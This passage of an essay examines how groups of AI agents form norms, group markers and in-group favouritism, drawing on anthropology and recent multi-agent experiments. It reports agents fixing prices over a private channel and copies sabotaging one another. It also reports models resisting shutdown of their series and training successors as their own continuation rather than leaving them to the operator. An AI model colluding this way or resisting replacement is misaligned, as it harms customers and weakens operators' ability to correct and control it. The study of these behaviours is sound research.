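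The effect of the operator deleting the notes would depend partly on the date. In February, agents in the middle of a task may still have the rule in their contexts and could write it down again, but on the day of a replacement no agent would be left to do so. A real team might have another source, because hundreds of old changes in the shop's code would still include instructions for undoing them. New agents might imitate these without rejecting work that lacked them, in which case the habit would survive without the norm.

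The operator could also use the notes for training. *Cortex* (2026) describes a version of this method, known as context distillation, in which a student model that doesn't see the notes learns to respond like a teacher model that does. The shop's agents would then follow the rule without the notes, because it would be stored in their weights. If the operator trained the next model from this one, the rule would probably carry over, but it would be lost if the operator switched to another company's model.

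| What the operator does with the notes | Next model descends from the old one | Next model comes from another lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | Habit probably survives, with some loss | Habit probably survives, with some loss |
| Deletes them on the day of replacement | Habit disappears | Habit disappears |
| Trains the old model on them, then deletes them | Habit probably survives | Habit disappears |

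A team's habits would be hardest to remove if the operator kept the notes and trained every new model on them.

How the operator stores what the model has learned also matters. According to *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026), packing many contexts into one add-on to a model is fragile. The paper's method gives each context its own add-on, which the software activates when a request needs it. The habits of several teams might mix in a single add-on, while separate add-ons could keep them distinct even if all the teams ran on the same underlying model.

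### Clans and superorganisms

According to two older arguments, copies would be loyal to one another. Both arguments are about emulations, computer models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to think and act as those people would. Nobody has built one yet.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects clans to form more effective coalitions than families do today. He suggests, in a passage Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, that an emulation among members of other clans might feel like an expatriate. Copies would probably think of themselves as the same person if they split up to carry out a shared plan, but would be more likely to see themselves as different people if they openly disagreed. Clans might therefore discourage disagreement and dwell on memories of early life, which all their members share. Ethnic groups often use stories of a common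 origin in a similar way.

Hanson expects loyalty to follow descent only in part. According to the chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?*, clans would advertise the abilities their members share, but individual emulations would take their identity more from their team than from their clan. Caplan doubts that clans would form, because he expects emulations to be more like robots and to belong to their owners' teams. Today's agents fit Caplan's picture better in at least one respect, since operators decide which agents work together.

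*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that economic competition could favor superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An employer could save a copy of a worker at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. This might multiply the worker's output several times, but only if the copies did not resist deletion. In a competitive market, wages would fall to the cost of running the computers, and lineages that accepted deletion could then drive out those that did not.

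Some people might accept deletion because they would regard another copy as a continuation of themselves. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. An organisation could also test a saved copy's loyalties thoroughly before multiplying it, then soon replace each copy with a fresh one, before its values could drift. Frequent resets would prevent new groups from forming inside the superorganism, so the lasting divisions would be between superorganisms.

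Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that even copies with identical values might coordinate badly. Constantly returning to one saved version would also lose much of what the copies had learned from different tasks, because there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind. Contracts and property rights could secure most of the same gains while giving up less. A reader's comment below the post adds that the outcome depends on which values the copies share. Copies that all put the individual first will not sacrifice themselves for one another just because their values match. Two copies that both want to lead the team will conflict because they have the same ambition.

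I think this last objection shows that similarity doesn't automatically produce loyalty. Shulman's argument can survive the objection because it relies on choosing and testing copies that already have the right loyalties. Family feeling and a fear of death would also affect how humans responded to being copied. Language models learn from text full of both, but that doesn't show that they will act on either.

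### Whether similar agents are loyal

In Anthropic's experiments, copies acted alike both when they helped one another and when they harmed one another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. In one run, agents competing for limited computing capacity submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted only 117. But when Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods and gave them a private channel, they began fixing prices almost immediately. Copies of one model have also sabotaged one another when their instructions conflicted.

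Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models treat a supposed copy differently. In each of 20 rounds, two players each received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. A player got back only 0.8 of each point it put in, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. But if two players were certain to make the same choice, each would earn 16 points by contributing everything and only 10 by contributing nothing. Selfish copies would therefore have a reason to cooperate if they could count on thinking alike.

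Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing against themselves, although the opponent was a different model. When GPT-4o was told to maximise its own score, being told this raised its average contribution by between 1.2 and 3 points, depending on the opponent's instructions. When it was told to put the common good first, the same statement lowered its average contribution by about 2 points. In a second version with reworded instructions, no reminders of the opponent's identity, and no request for reasoning, the increase disappeared and the decrease shrank to 1 point or less.

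In a third version, four real copies played together. When told they were playing copies, Claude Sonnet 4 agents instructed to favour the common good gave up to 2.5 points more per round, Llama 4 agents instructed to be selfish gave less, and GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly. The players were copies in every game, so any change in behaviour came from what they were told, not from the similarity itself. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the stakes were imaginary, but the results give little support to the idea that copies are generally loyal to each other.

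Loyalty may depend instead on what a model takes itself to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on short statements about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model was trained to identify as its weights, another as its whole family of related models, and others as a goal, a set of preferences, or a single running instance. The statements expressed no wishes and recommended no actions. Hao and Ho then asked each version whether an identical copy running elsewhere was itself, and whether it would approve a plan to shut it down, delete its weights and give its work to a replacement. The table gives averages across the five models.

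| What the model learned that it was | Called an identical copy itself | Approved an identical replacement | Approved an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its family of models | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| One running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

At first, the models almost never regarded a copy as themselves, and were slightly more willing to hand their work to a stranger than to a copy. A small amount of training reversed that preference. This fits the constructivist view of ethnic groups, in which common descent matters once people believe it makes them one people.

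The models that identified with their family came closest to Shulman's superorganisms. They were 27 percentage points more likely than untrained models to reject a plan to end their model series, but less likely to object to changes in their own weights, goals or preferences. Some also favoured their own kind when an operator asked them to design a successor. Given a choice, they trained it to be their continuation 48 percent of the time. Untrained models did so 4 percent of the time and otherwise left the successor under the operator's control.

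Hao and Ho trained each version only once. They relied on multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and a model that approved of copying itself in its answers might never try to do it. The questions concerned survival and succession, but an agent could accept a copy as its replacement and still treat that copy no better than a stranger when the two had to share work.

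## Group markers and favouritism towards one's own group

Resemblance is a poor guide to who belongs to the same group. A model may treat its own copies no better than strangers, even though they are nearly identical to it. Among people, BaYaka foragers and Ngandu farmers in the Central African Republic live in the same villages and routinely exchange food, yet they remain two peoples. A difference becomes a group identity when people use it to tell who belongs to their group, and contact between groups can encourage them to do so.

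### Barth and Bateson on contact

In *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries*, a collection he edited in 1969, Fredrik Barth argued that an ethnic group is defined by the boundary its members maintain. Anthropologists had tended to think of an ethnic group as a set of people with a distinctive culture, preserved by distance from their neighbours. In Barth's view, members and their neighbours treat a few features, such as dress or dialect, as signs of who belongs, and ignore many others. The rest of the culture can change without ending the group, as it did when the Acadians gave up wheat bread and cellars.

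People can even cross the boundary between groups without weakening it. A chapter by Gunnar Haaland describes Fur farmers in Sudan who built up herds of cattle, became nomads, and came to count as Baggara, the Arab herders of the region. The Fur and Baggara remained distinct because these families had moved from one group to the other.

Gregory Bateson had argued in the 1930s, after fieldwork among the Iatmul of New Guinea, that contact can also drive groups apart. He used the word schismogenesis for differences that grow because each side reacts to the other. Sometimes both sides try to outdo each other at the same thing, as when one clan's boasting provokes louder boasting from another. In other cases they do opposite things, as when one side gives orders and the other submits, which may invite more orders. Noah Webster's campaign for American spelling was a mild case of people choosing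 to differ from a group they knew well.

If Barth and Bateson are right, isolation can explain how groups come to differ, but not why the differences matter to them. People in a village that has never met an outsider have little use for a sign that they belong to it. Most likely, partial separation produces differences, and contact then turns a few of them into signs of membership.

### How a marker comes to predict behaviour

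*Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (McElreath, Boyd and Richerson, 2003) models this sequence mathematically. Each person follows one of two norms, 1 or 0, which others cannot see in advance. In every period, each person meets a partner from their own group. Both earn 1 + δ if they follow the same norm and 1 if they don't, so δ is the benefit of sharing expectations. Each person also has one of two visible markers, such as styles of dress, that don't affect earnings.

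People prefer partners with their own marker. They meet someone at random with probability e, and otherwise meet someone who shares their marker. They also imitate the successful, so combinations of norm and marker that earn more than average will spread. The share of the group that follows norm 1 changes in each period by

Δp₁ = δU(p₁ − p₀)[1 − (1 − e)R²]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of people who follow norms 1 and 0, U is p₁ multiplied by p₀, and R is the correlation between norm and marker. When R is 0, the more common norm spreads because its followers more often meet people who share it. When R is 1 and e is 0, the expression in square brackets is 0. People then always find partners who share their norm, so a minority can keep its norm while living among the majority.

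At the start, however, people's markers don't predict their norms. The correlation first arises when groups mix. Suppose that in one group 90 percent of people follow norm 1 rather than norm 0, and 90 percent have marker 1 rather than marker 0, while in a second group of the same size both figures are 10 percent. Within each group, norms and markers are independent. If the groups mix completely, half the people follow each norm and half have each marker, but 82 percent have a marker that matches their norm, so a stranger's marker now predicts their norm 82 percent of the time.

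With less mixing, the covariance D, which measures how far norm and marker go together, changes by

ΔD = m[D̄ − D + (p₁ − p̄₁)(q₁ − q̄₁)]

Here m is the fraction of the group that newcomers replace, q₁ is the share with marker 1, and a bar denotes the average in the neighbouring groups. The last term creates a correlation whenever the newcomers' home groups differ from the local one in both norm and marker. The correlation then grows because people with the most common combination meet more partners who share their norm, earn more, and attract more imitators.

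In one simulation, norm 1 began with 55 percent support in one group and 45 percent in the other, and the same marker was in the majority in both. The groups ended with different norms and different markers. This doesn't happen if there is too much migration, which makes the norms alike, or if people often learn their norm from one person and their marker from another, which breaks the link between norm and marker. Markers never became stable in simulations where the norms failed to diverge.

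The groups had to start apart for a correlation between markers and norms to form, but they did not always have to stay apart. When people chose partners strictly by marker and always copied both traits together, the two types could mix completely in space and remain distinct. In a ring of ten groups, the correlation was strongest at the borders between norms and weak deep inside each territory. Isolation cannot easily explain that pattern, since people at a border have the most contact with outsiders. McElreath and colleagues mention supporting data from the Lake Baringo region of Kenya that they consider inadequate as a test.

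The model also explains why a marker works better for coordination than for generosity. A selfish person could adopt the marker of a generous group and collect its gifts, so the marker would soon stop identifying generous people. In a coordination game, anyone who wore a false marker would only attract partners whose norm differed from their own. Punishment can change this, because if a group penalises members who don't give, newcomers need to match its giving as they would any other local rule.

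The model requires a group's markers and habits to stay linked, and agents might meet this condition more easily than people do. A new agent that starts with a copy of another agent's notes receives the team's name and habits together, so the link between them would rarely break. But the model also requires agents to choose their partners, and the operator's software usually chooses for them, as in the naming game.

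### Circles and triangles

Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, tested whether people would turn a meaningless marker into a useful one. They divided each population of ten players into two halves. Each player chose A or B. In one half, matching a partner on A paid 41 points and matching on B paid 21. The other half had the reverse payments. A mismatch paid 1 point in both halves.

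The game lasted 80 periods. In each period, players chose a letter and either a circle or a triangle. One random player from each half then moved to the other half, and nobody was told who had moved, not even the players who did. Each player then asked for either a partner with the same shape or any partner, and the pairs played. The shape did not directly affect the payment.

Players who had just earned 41 points usually kept both their letter and their shape. This preserved small correlations between the two, and shapes gradually became good predictors of letters. In the last five periods, 87 percent of players asked for a partner with their own shape. In a control condition, where the experimenters replaced the chosen shapes with random ones, the figure stayed at about 50 percent. Players averaged 27.5 points per period when their shapes were not replaced and 20.8 points in the control.

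Those requests were free, so some players might have just liked their own shape. The researchers therefore charged one point for a same-shape partner in a second experiment. In later periods, 55 to 60 percent of players still asked for one. Only 15 to 25 percent did so in two variations where shapes could not become informative. In one variation, both letters paid the same everywhere, so all players settled on A and had nothing to signal. In the other, players had to keep their first shape even after they moved.

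Most of the favouritism thus depended on the marker being useful. A model's family name resembles the permanent shape, because an agent cannot change it when joining another team. The name could still be informative, since some habits come with the model.

### Arbitrary labels among agents

Henri Tajfel and colleagues showed in 1971 that people favour their own group even when an experimenter has just assigned them to it on a meaningless basis. In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in populations of 20 agents, half labelled Kappa and half Tilon. Each turn, one agent got a random partner and chose an action towards it, such as a compliment, an offer to cooperate, a criticism, or a neutral response. Fixed rules converted these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1, which agents saw on later turns.

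Lee ran six small open models for 500 turns, 20 times in each condition. When the group labels were hidden, average trust in the two groups differed by less than 0.01. When the labels were visible, agents of every model favoured their own group. The final gap in trust ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3, and it was still growing when the runs ended. Agents were less warm to outsiders but did not criticise them more, and Qwen3 agents gave outsiders neutral responses about 30 percentage points more often. An operator who counted compliments and criticisms without checking who received them would miss the bias.

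*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found that agents' favouritism depended much less on group labels than on what they had seen their groups do. The study covered 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and every gift went into the records of the agents involved. Chen then gave the agents single decisions that differed in one respect, such as whether they could see the labels or the history.

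Agents had to give away all ten points in one version and could keep some for themselves in the other. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own side minus those it gave to the other. When agents had no history and had to give away every point, the label alone led GPT-4.1 mini agents to give about 8.1 points to their own side and 1.9 to the other, a gap of 6.2. The gap fell to 1.8 when agents could keep points. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it fell from 9.6 to 2.3. The median gap for the 12 OpenAI models with a large label effect fell from about 6 to about 2.

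Past play had the opposite pattern. Ten rounds added 7.8 points to GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism when giving had a cost, but only 0.4 when giving was free, because the label had already pushed favouritism close to the maximum. The effect grew with the number of rounds and extended to strangers who had one of the two labels but had not yet played with anyone.

Differences in study design explain some of the conflict with Lee's results. Lee's agents gave up nothing by giving compliments, and Chen also found large label effects when favouritism required no sacrifice. Lee's agents also saw trust scores that reflected earlier choices, so the label and the history it helped to create both contributed to the final gap. Lee's other 2026 study, *Toward a Social Psychology of AI*, had no such history. According to Chen, it sorted agents into arbitrary groups before a single decision, which again required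 no sacrifice.

Lee did test scarcity, by limiting each agent to two offers of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its turns. The bias did not rise significantly for any model, and for OLMo it disappeared. This is weaker evidence than Chen's about what happens when favouritism requires a sacrifice, because Lee's agents still gave up nothing of their own. The software also turned offers beyond the limit into neutral responses, which would have reduced the measured bias anyway.

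The label still mattered in Chen's results. The groups in the live games had nothing else to distinguish them, so the label must have started the favouritism that later agents saw in their records. GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies. Without any initial favouritism, its agents saw an even-handed history and kept dividing equally. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did much the same.

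These experiments are sensitive to details of the prompt. Rewriting Chen's prompt in plain prose removed the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, although the effect appeared with all four wordings in the nine stronger OpenAI models. In a similar task described in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the model gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points in up to 24 percent of cases. Any measure of favouritism would then leave out the agents that refused.

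### What agents have seen their group do

To find out which parts of the history mattered, Chen replaced the ten rounds with invented records. Agents saw the candidates' names but not their labels, so they could tell who belonged to which group only from the records. The table shows the favouritism when agents could keep points. A negative number means that an agent gave more to the other group.

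| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone divided equally | Own group favoured the other | Groups favoured themselves, but this member was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
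| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All 18 models favoured the other side after seeing their own group do so. Built-in loyalty to the label would not produce that result. The last column covers cases where a person's record conflicts with the group's. The 11 stronger OpenAI models preferred the generous outsider, and the four smallest preferred the stingy member of their own group. Unusually, Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards its own side.

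Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. Some may instead have been returning favours, because in a group that favours itself, the other members have presumably been generous to the agent too. One of Chen's controls helps separate the two explanations by showing agents only their own past gifts. GPT-5.6 Terra still favoured its group by 6.3 points, which cannot be explained by returning favours but could be explained by consistency with its own past gifts. GPT-6 Astra's favouritism fell to 0.2, so it remains possible that this model was returning favours.

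Agents recognised individuals as well as groups. When Chen hid the labels and gave the two candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. When the labels were visible, new names made little difference. Hiding labels therefore stops agents from extending favouritism to strangers, but it isn't enough to prevent favouritism among agents that already know one another.

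Chen also tested how agents reacted when members of their own group turned on them for five rounds. Agents' self-reported attachment to the group fell sharply on every OpenAI model. Apologising and returning the points both helped, but on 14 of the 15 models the best remedy was a public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group. Fifteen rounds later, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism stood at 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.9 after repayment, 6.1 after an apology, and 2.3 when nothing was done. As a sanction, a reprimand gives the victim evidence that the group still has a norm against such treatment.

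Agents seldom changed groups of their own accord. In a version with three groups of unequal wealth, agents running on 14 of the 15 models accepted at most 10 percent of the free offers to move. When the richest other group invited them, 93 percent of GPT-4o agents agreed to move, but almost none running on several stronger models did. Chen then showed agents an invented future in which they had moved. On 14 models, they favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one. This matches Barth's account of the Fur and the Baggara, in which the boundary between the groups remains even though people cross it.

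Agents may not keep to an assigned identity when it conflicts with the model's existing leanings. In *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Song and Wang (2026) divided 30 GPT-4o agents into environmentalists, supporters of economic growth, and neutral residents, and had them debate a planned waste incinerator. When a researcher posing as a new resident made a reasoned case for the environment, 90 percent of the neutral agents were persuaded, and some supporters of growth wavered. A reasoned case for growth persuaded hardly any agents. Two groups of agents running on the same model may therefore drift towards one opinion, whatever identities they were assigned.

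### Whose answers agents accept

Favouritism can also affect what agents believe. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas, which are short descriptions of a character to play. When an agent had answered a question correctly by itself, they showed it two different wrong answers, one from a peer with a similar persona and one from a peer with a dissimilar one. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B agents all adopted the similar peer's answer more often. The difference grew as the personas became less alike and nearly vanished when the researchers hid the personas. However, the agents may have been portraying whom their characters would trust, so the result may not apply to agents without personas.

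Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used plain group labels instead. They showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. When the peers had no labels, the models switched to that answer 13.3 percent of the time. The table shows the rates for labelled peers.

| Groups | All peers from the model's own group | All peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
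| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The figures for human peers and for a model's own family are too close to 13.3 percent to count as clear effects. In general, the models discounted outsiders more than they trusted insiders. People react more strongly in both directions. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, people accepted an obviously wrong answer 32 percent of the time without group labels, 58 percent when it came from their own group, and 8 percent when it came from another group.

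A correct answer from one outsider could make models more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer. With one such outsider, they followed their group 21.4 percent of the time. A dissenter from their own group made no clear difference. For people, by contrast, a single dissenter usually makes it much easier to resist a majority.

The models were less willing to adopt an outsider's answer than a stranger's, which looks a little like schismogenesis. The experiment did not test for schismogenesis itself, in which the models would abandon an answer they already held because outsiders had given it too. Distrust of outsiders also made the models more accurate because the peers were always wrong, but it would presumably make them less accurate when the outsiders were right.

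Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. They then accepted the wrong answer 6.7 percent of the time from unlabelled peers, 8.1 percent from their own group, and 5.6 percent from the other group. Small differences remained only for the blue and green groups. The result for model families is also limited because the outsiders were always GPT models, so some models may have reacted to GPT's reputation rather than to its being from another family.

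### Labels and writing style

Operators who combine models from several companies may reveal each agent's model family in its name or in message headers. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing agents these labels. Groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from up to five open model families, had to agree on a leader or on which members to remove. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The group succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained by supporting another from its own family.

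The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes. They scored how well the clusters matched the families, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match. In some runs they shuffled the labels, so that a Qwen agent and its peers might be told that it was a Gemma agent. The table gives the scores for groups of 12 with equal numbers from each family.

| Task | No labels, compared with true families | True labels | Shuffled labels, compared with labels | Shuffled labels, compared with true families |
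|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a leader | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Removing members | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

The clusters followed the labels even when the labels were false. Colours such as teal and coral also divided the groups, so the companies' reputations cannot fully explain the division. The division also hurt performance. Groups of 12 with true labels took 46 percent more rounds to choose a leader than unlabelled groups and were 14 percent less likely to succeed. When they had to remove members, they were 39 percent less likely to succeed than unlabelled groups.

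Differences in design may explain why labels mattered here but did little in Chen's study once favouritism meant giving up points. Chen's agents gave up their own points in the same decision, while the harm here fell on the whole group and appeared only later. Some of the games here also ran for 20 rounds or more, long enough for an early preference to become a pattern that others could see and follow. The agents need not have felt any loyalty, since an agent that has to choose between otherwise indistinguishable peers may use a label because nothing else is available.

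Each model family has its own habits of phrasing, which can reveal an agent's family much as an accent reveals where a person comes from. To find out whether this mattered, Del Giudice and colleagues measured how predictable each agent's messages were to another agent's model. Messages from the same family were more predictable by up to 0.07 nats per character (a nat is a unit of log-probability). At that maximum, the difference over 100 characters is 7 nats, which would make a message from the same family about 1,100 times as probable as one from another family.

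That difference followed the agents' true families, whatever the labels were. However, how likely agents were to adopt a peer's vote depended on the labels. The text gave agents evidence of who belonged to their own family, but they did not divide along those lines. Models often prefer their own writing when they grade text, but in these games a shared style had little influence compared with a visible label.

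Operators can remove this source of division by keeping model names in their own records and out of the agents' messages, but that may not work indefinitely. In the experiment with shapes, people paid for partners with their own marker mainly when it helped them to coordinate. Agents that could choose whom to work with would have a reason to attend to each other's phrasing if it came to predict which date format an agent used or which code it would reject. None of these AI studies tested this, because the researchers chose the labels, and the labels predicted nothing useful to the agents.

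## When groups with different norms meet

Suppose two companies merge, and the agents that ran their online shops now have to run one shop together. One team writes dates with the day first and the other with the month first, so some parcels leave months late. The teams also share a computing budget. One team's norm is to spend it wherever it earns most, and the other's is to divide it equally among teams. One manager has also told the first team to move all customer records to a new database, while another has told the second team to leave them where they are.

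All three problems could cause the same symptoms, such as stalled work and agents undoing one another's changes. But a translation rule can fix the dates, while resolving the budget dispute requires an agreement about fairness, and resolving the contradictory orders requires two managers to talk to each other. The teams' separate histories could explain the date formats and the ideas about fairness, but not the contradictory orders.

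*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls such failures miscoordination or conflict. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to align their actions. Conflict occurs when agents' goals partly differ and the outcome could be better for one of them without being worse for any other. The date formats lead to miscoordination, while the budget and the database could lead to conflict. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models improve, but warn that conflict may get worse.

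### Mismatched conventions

Drivers in the United States pull over to the right for an ambulance, and drivers in India pull over to the left. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule and another on the Indian one, then put them on the same simulated road. The two copies failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 trials, while copies without this training failed in two.

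The cost of such a difference is easy to work out with the scoring that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used in their study of networks, which gave 100 points for a match and took away 50 for a mismatch. Suppose agents match 95 percent of the time within their own group and 5 percent of the time with outsiders. Their average scores per encounter are then

within the group: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−50) = 92.5

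with outsiders: 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (−50) = −42.5

An agent that adopted the outsiders' convention would swap these two scores. It would average 92.5 with outsiders and −42.5 with its own group. If q is the share of its encounters that are with outsiders, its overall average is

keeping its convention: 92.5 − 135q

switching: −42.5 + 135q

The two are equal when q is one half, so an agent gains by switching only if more than half of its contacts are outsiders. If 40 percent are outsiders, it earns 38.5 points by keeping its convention and 11.5 by switching. Two conventions can therefore survive a lot of regular contact between groups, as they did with the clusters in that study.

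Differences in norms are less likely to survive when one group is much smaller. If 10 agents join 90 others and everyone meets at random, each newcomer will meet members of the larger group in 91 percent of its encounters, while each of the 90 will meet newcomers in only 10 percent. So only the newcomers would do better by switching norms.

If a group also fines its members 45 points each time they use the outsiders' convention with one another, switching benefits an agent only when outsiders make up more than 57 percent of its contacts. If both groups fine anyone who uses the wrong convention, the threshold returns to one half, but an agent loses more points in every meeting with an outsider.

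All of this assumes that an agent treats everyone alike. An agent that could tell the groups apart could follow each group's convention when dealing with that group, and average 92.5 with everybody. The groups would still differ, but the difference would do very little harm.

### Cross-play

A team that has diverged from others may still work perfectly well by itself, so researchers cannot detect the divergence from its own results. They look for it with cross-play, which pairs agents that formed their habits separately. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used cross-play on agents that had learned the card game Hanabi through self-play, which means playing with their own training partners. Hanabi players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from one another.

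The agents scored an average of 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from separate training runs of the same method. In one pairing, an agent gave a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Hu and colleagues then shuffled the colours differently for each player during training, so that agents could not attach a private meaning to any one colour. This raised the average score with agents from other runs to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with another training aid. The scores with training partners hardly changed, so most of the private conventions had brought no benefit.

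An operator could use the same method on teams of agents. The table shows what the scores from the earlier example would look like for three imaginary teams.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 92.5 | 92.5 | −42.5 |
| Team B | 92.5 | 92.5 | −42.5 |
| Team C | −42.5 | −42.5 | 92.5 |

Each team does well by itself, but C cannot work with the others. A and B have compatible conventions, even if they have never been in contact. If C also scored badly by itself, its agents would probably just be bad at the task. Pairs within a team should consist of agents that have not worked together before, because otherwise a high score might reflect the two agents' familiarity with each other instead of a convention of the whole team.

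The Hanabi agents were small neural networks trained only on the game. Current language models coordinate much better with unfamiliar partners when that is the goal. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to play three cooperative games. Each model had up to two hours per program and could test the program only against copies of itself, but was told to write one that would play well with programs from other runs.

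In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, players trained by ordinary self-play scored 154 with their training partners and −55 with strangers. The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote scored 138 and 137. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together, and the best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Exceptions included a kitchen where Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 with themselves and 120 with one another. Weaker models generally did worse. Memory of published solutions probably explains little of the success, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the game's six standard kitchens.

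The result depended heavily on the instructions. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise the score a program achieved with itself, more capable models showed a larger gap between that score and the score with unfamiliar partners. This may be closer to the position of an ordinary team, which succeeds when its own members work well together and has little reason to keep its habits intelligible to anyone else. Better models could therefore make teams diverge more, unless someone asks them to stay compatible. However, every run started afresh, so the experiment did not test teams with habits built up over months of work.

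Writing a convention down can prevent most of the loss in performance when conventions clash. Chirra and colleagues paired the models' Hanabi programs with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular with human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 with the bot when the model had not read the conventions and 20.25 when it had, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with itself. Among today's strongest models, then, clashes between conventions should be easy to fix once somebody has noticed and described them.

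### Disagreement about what is fair

A written description helps less when the groups understand each other's rules and object to them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a survey of more than 300 Indian villages where labourers farmed a landowner's fields for a share of the crop. Nearly everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even ones with similar soil and rainfall. A landowner from one village and a labourer from another could both want an arrangement and still fail to agree, because each would consider a different share fair.

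*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a simple version of this problem. Two players each choose B or S and receive the payoffs below, with the first player's payoff listed first.

| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

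Both players want to match, but they prefer different matches. If both choose B, the total is 5 instead of 4, so a player who wants the greatest total will favour B. If both choose S, the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1, so a player who cares most about the worse-off will favour S. They could also let a coin toss decide which option they both choose. Their average payoffs would then be 3 and 1.5, the best outcome by a third standard, which multiplies the two payoffs. None of these principles favours either player as such, but if one player insists on the greatest total and the other insists on helping the worse-off, both will get nothing.

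Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. They trained pairs of agents in several games, then paired agents from separate training runs. In games with only one cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the new pairs usually cooperated. In games like the one above, the new pairs did somewhat worse than the original pairs if both agents followed the same principle of fairness, and much worse if they followed different ones. In a game about collecting coins, some agents also treated a partner's attempt to be fair by another principle as cheating and punished it.

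The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable principles instead of one. When such an agent noticed that its partner was following a different principle, it picked again from its set, and it punished only behaviour that fitted none of them. In the game with B and S, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets shared no principle. But an agent that accepts two principles will end up following whichever one an inflexible partner insists on. If a flexible group met an inflexible one, the flexible group would probably give up its norm.

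The researchers chose these agents' principles, so the experiment does not show that groups of agents would develop different ideas of fairness by themselves. The agents were also small networks that knew each other's payoffs exactly. Nor does the experiment show how an agent could tell a principled partner from a selfish one. In the game above, maximising the total happens to benefit the first player, and helping the worse-off benefits the second. An operator could test whether an agent is principled by swapping the players' positions. An agent that sincerely favours the greatest total would still choose B when B earned it only 1 point.

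### Whether payoffs in a prompt reveal norms

In most of these games, the experimenter gave the agents their goal. The prompt in Ashery and colleagues' naming game listed the scores for a match and a mismatch and set each player's objective as maximising its own points. In the donor game, the prompt likewise instructed agents to finish with as many units as possible. Do experiments of this kind show that agents have norms?

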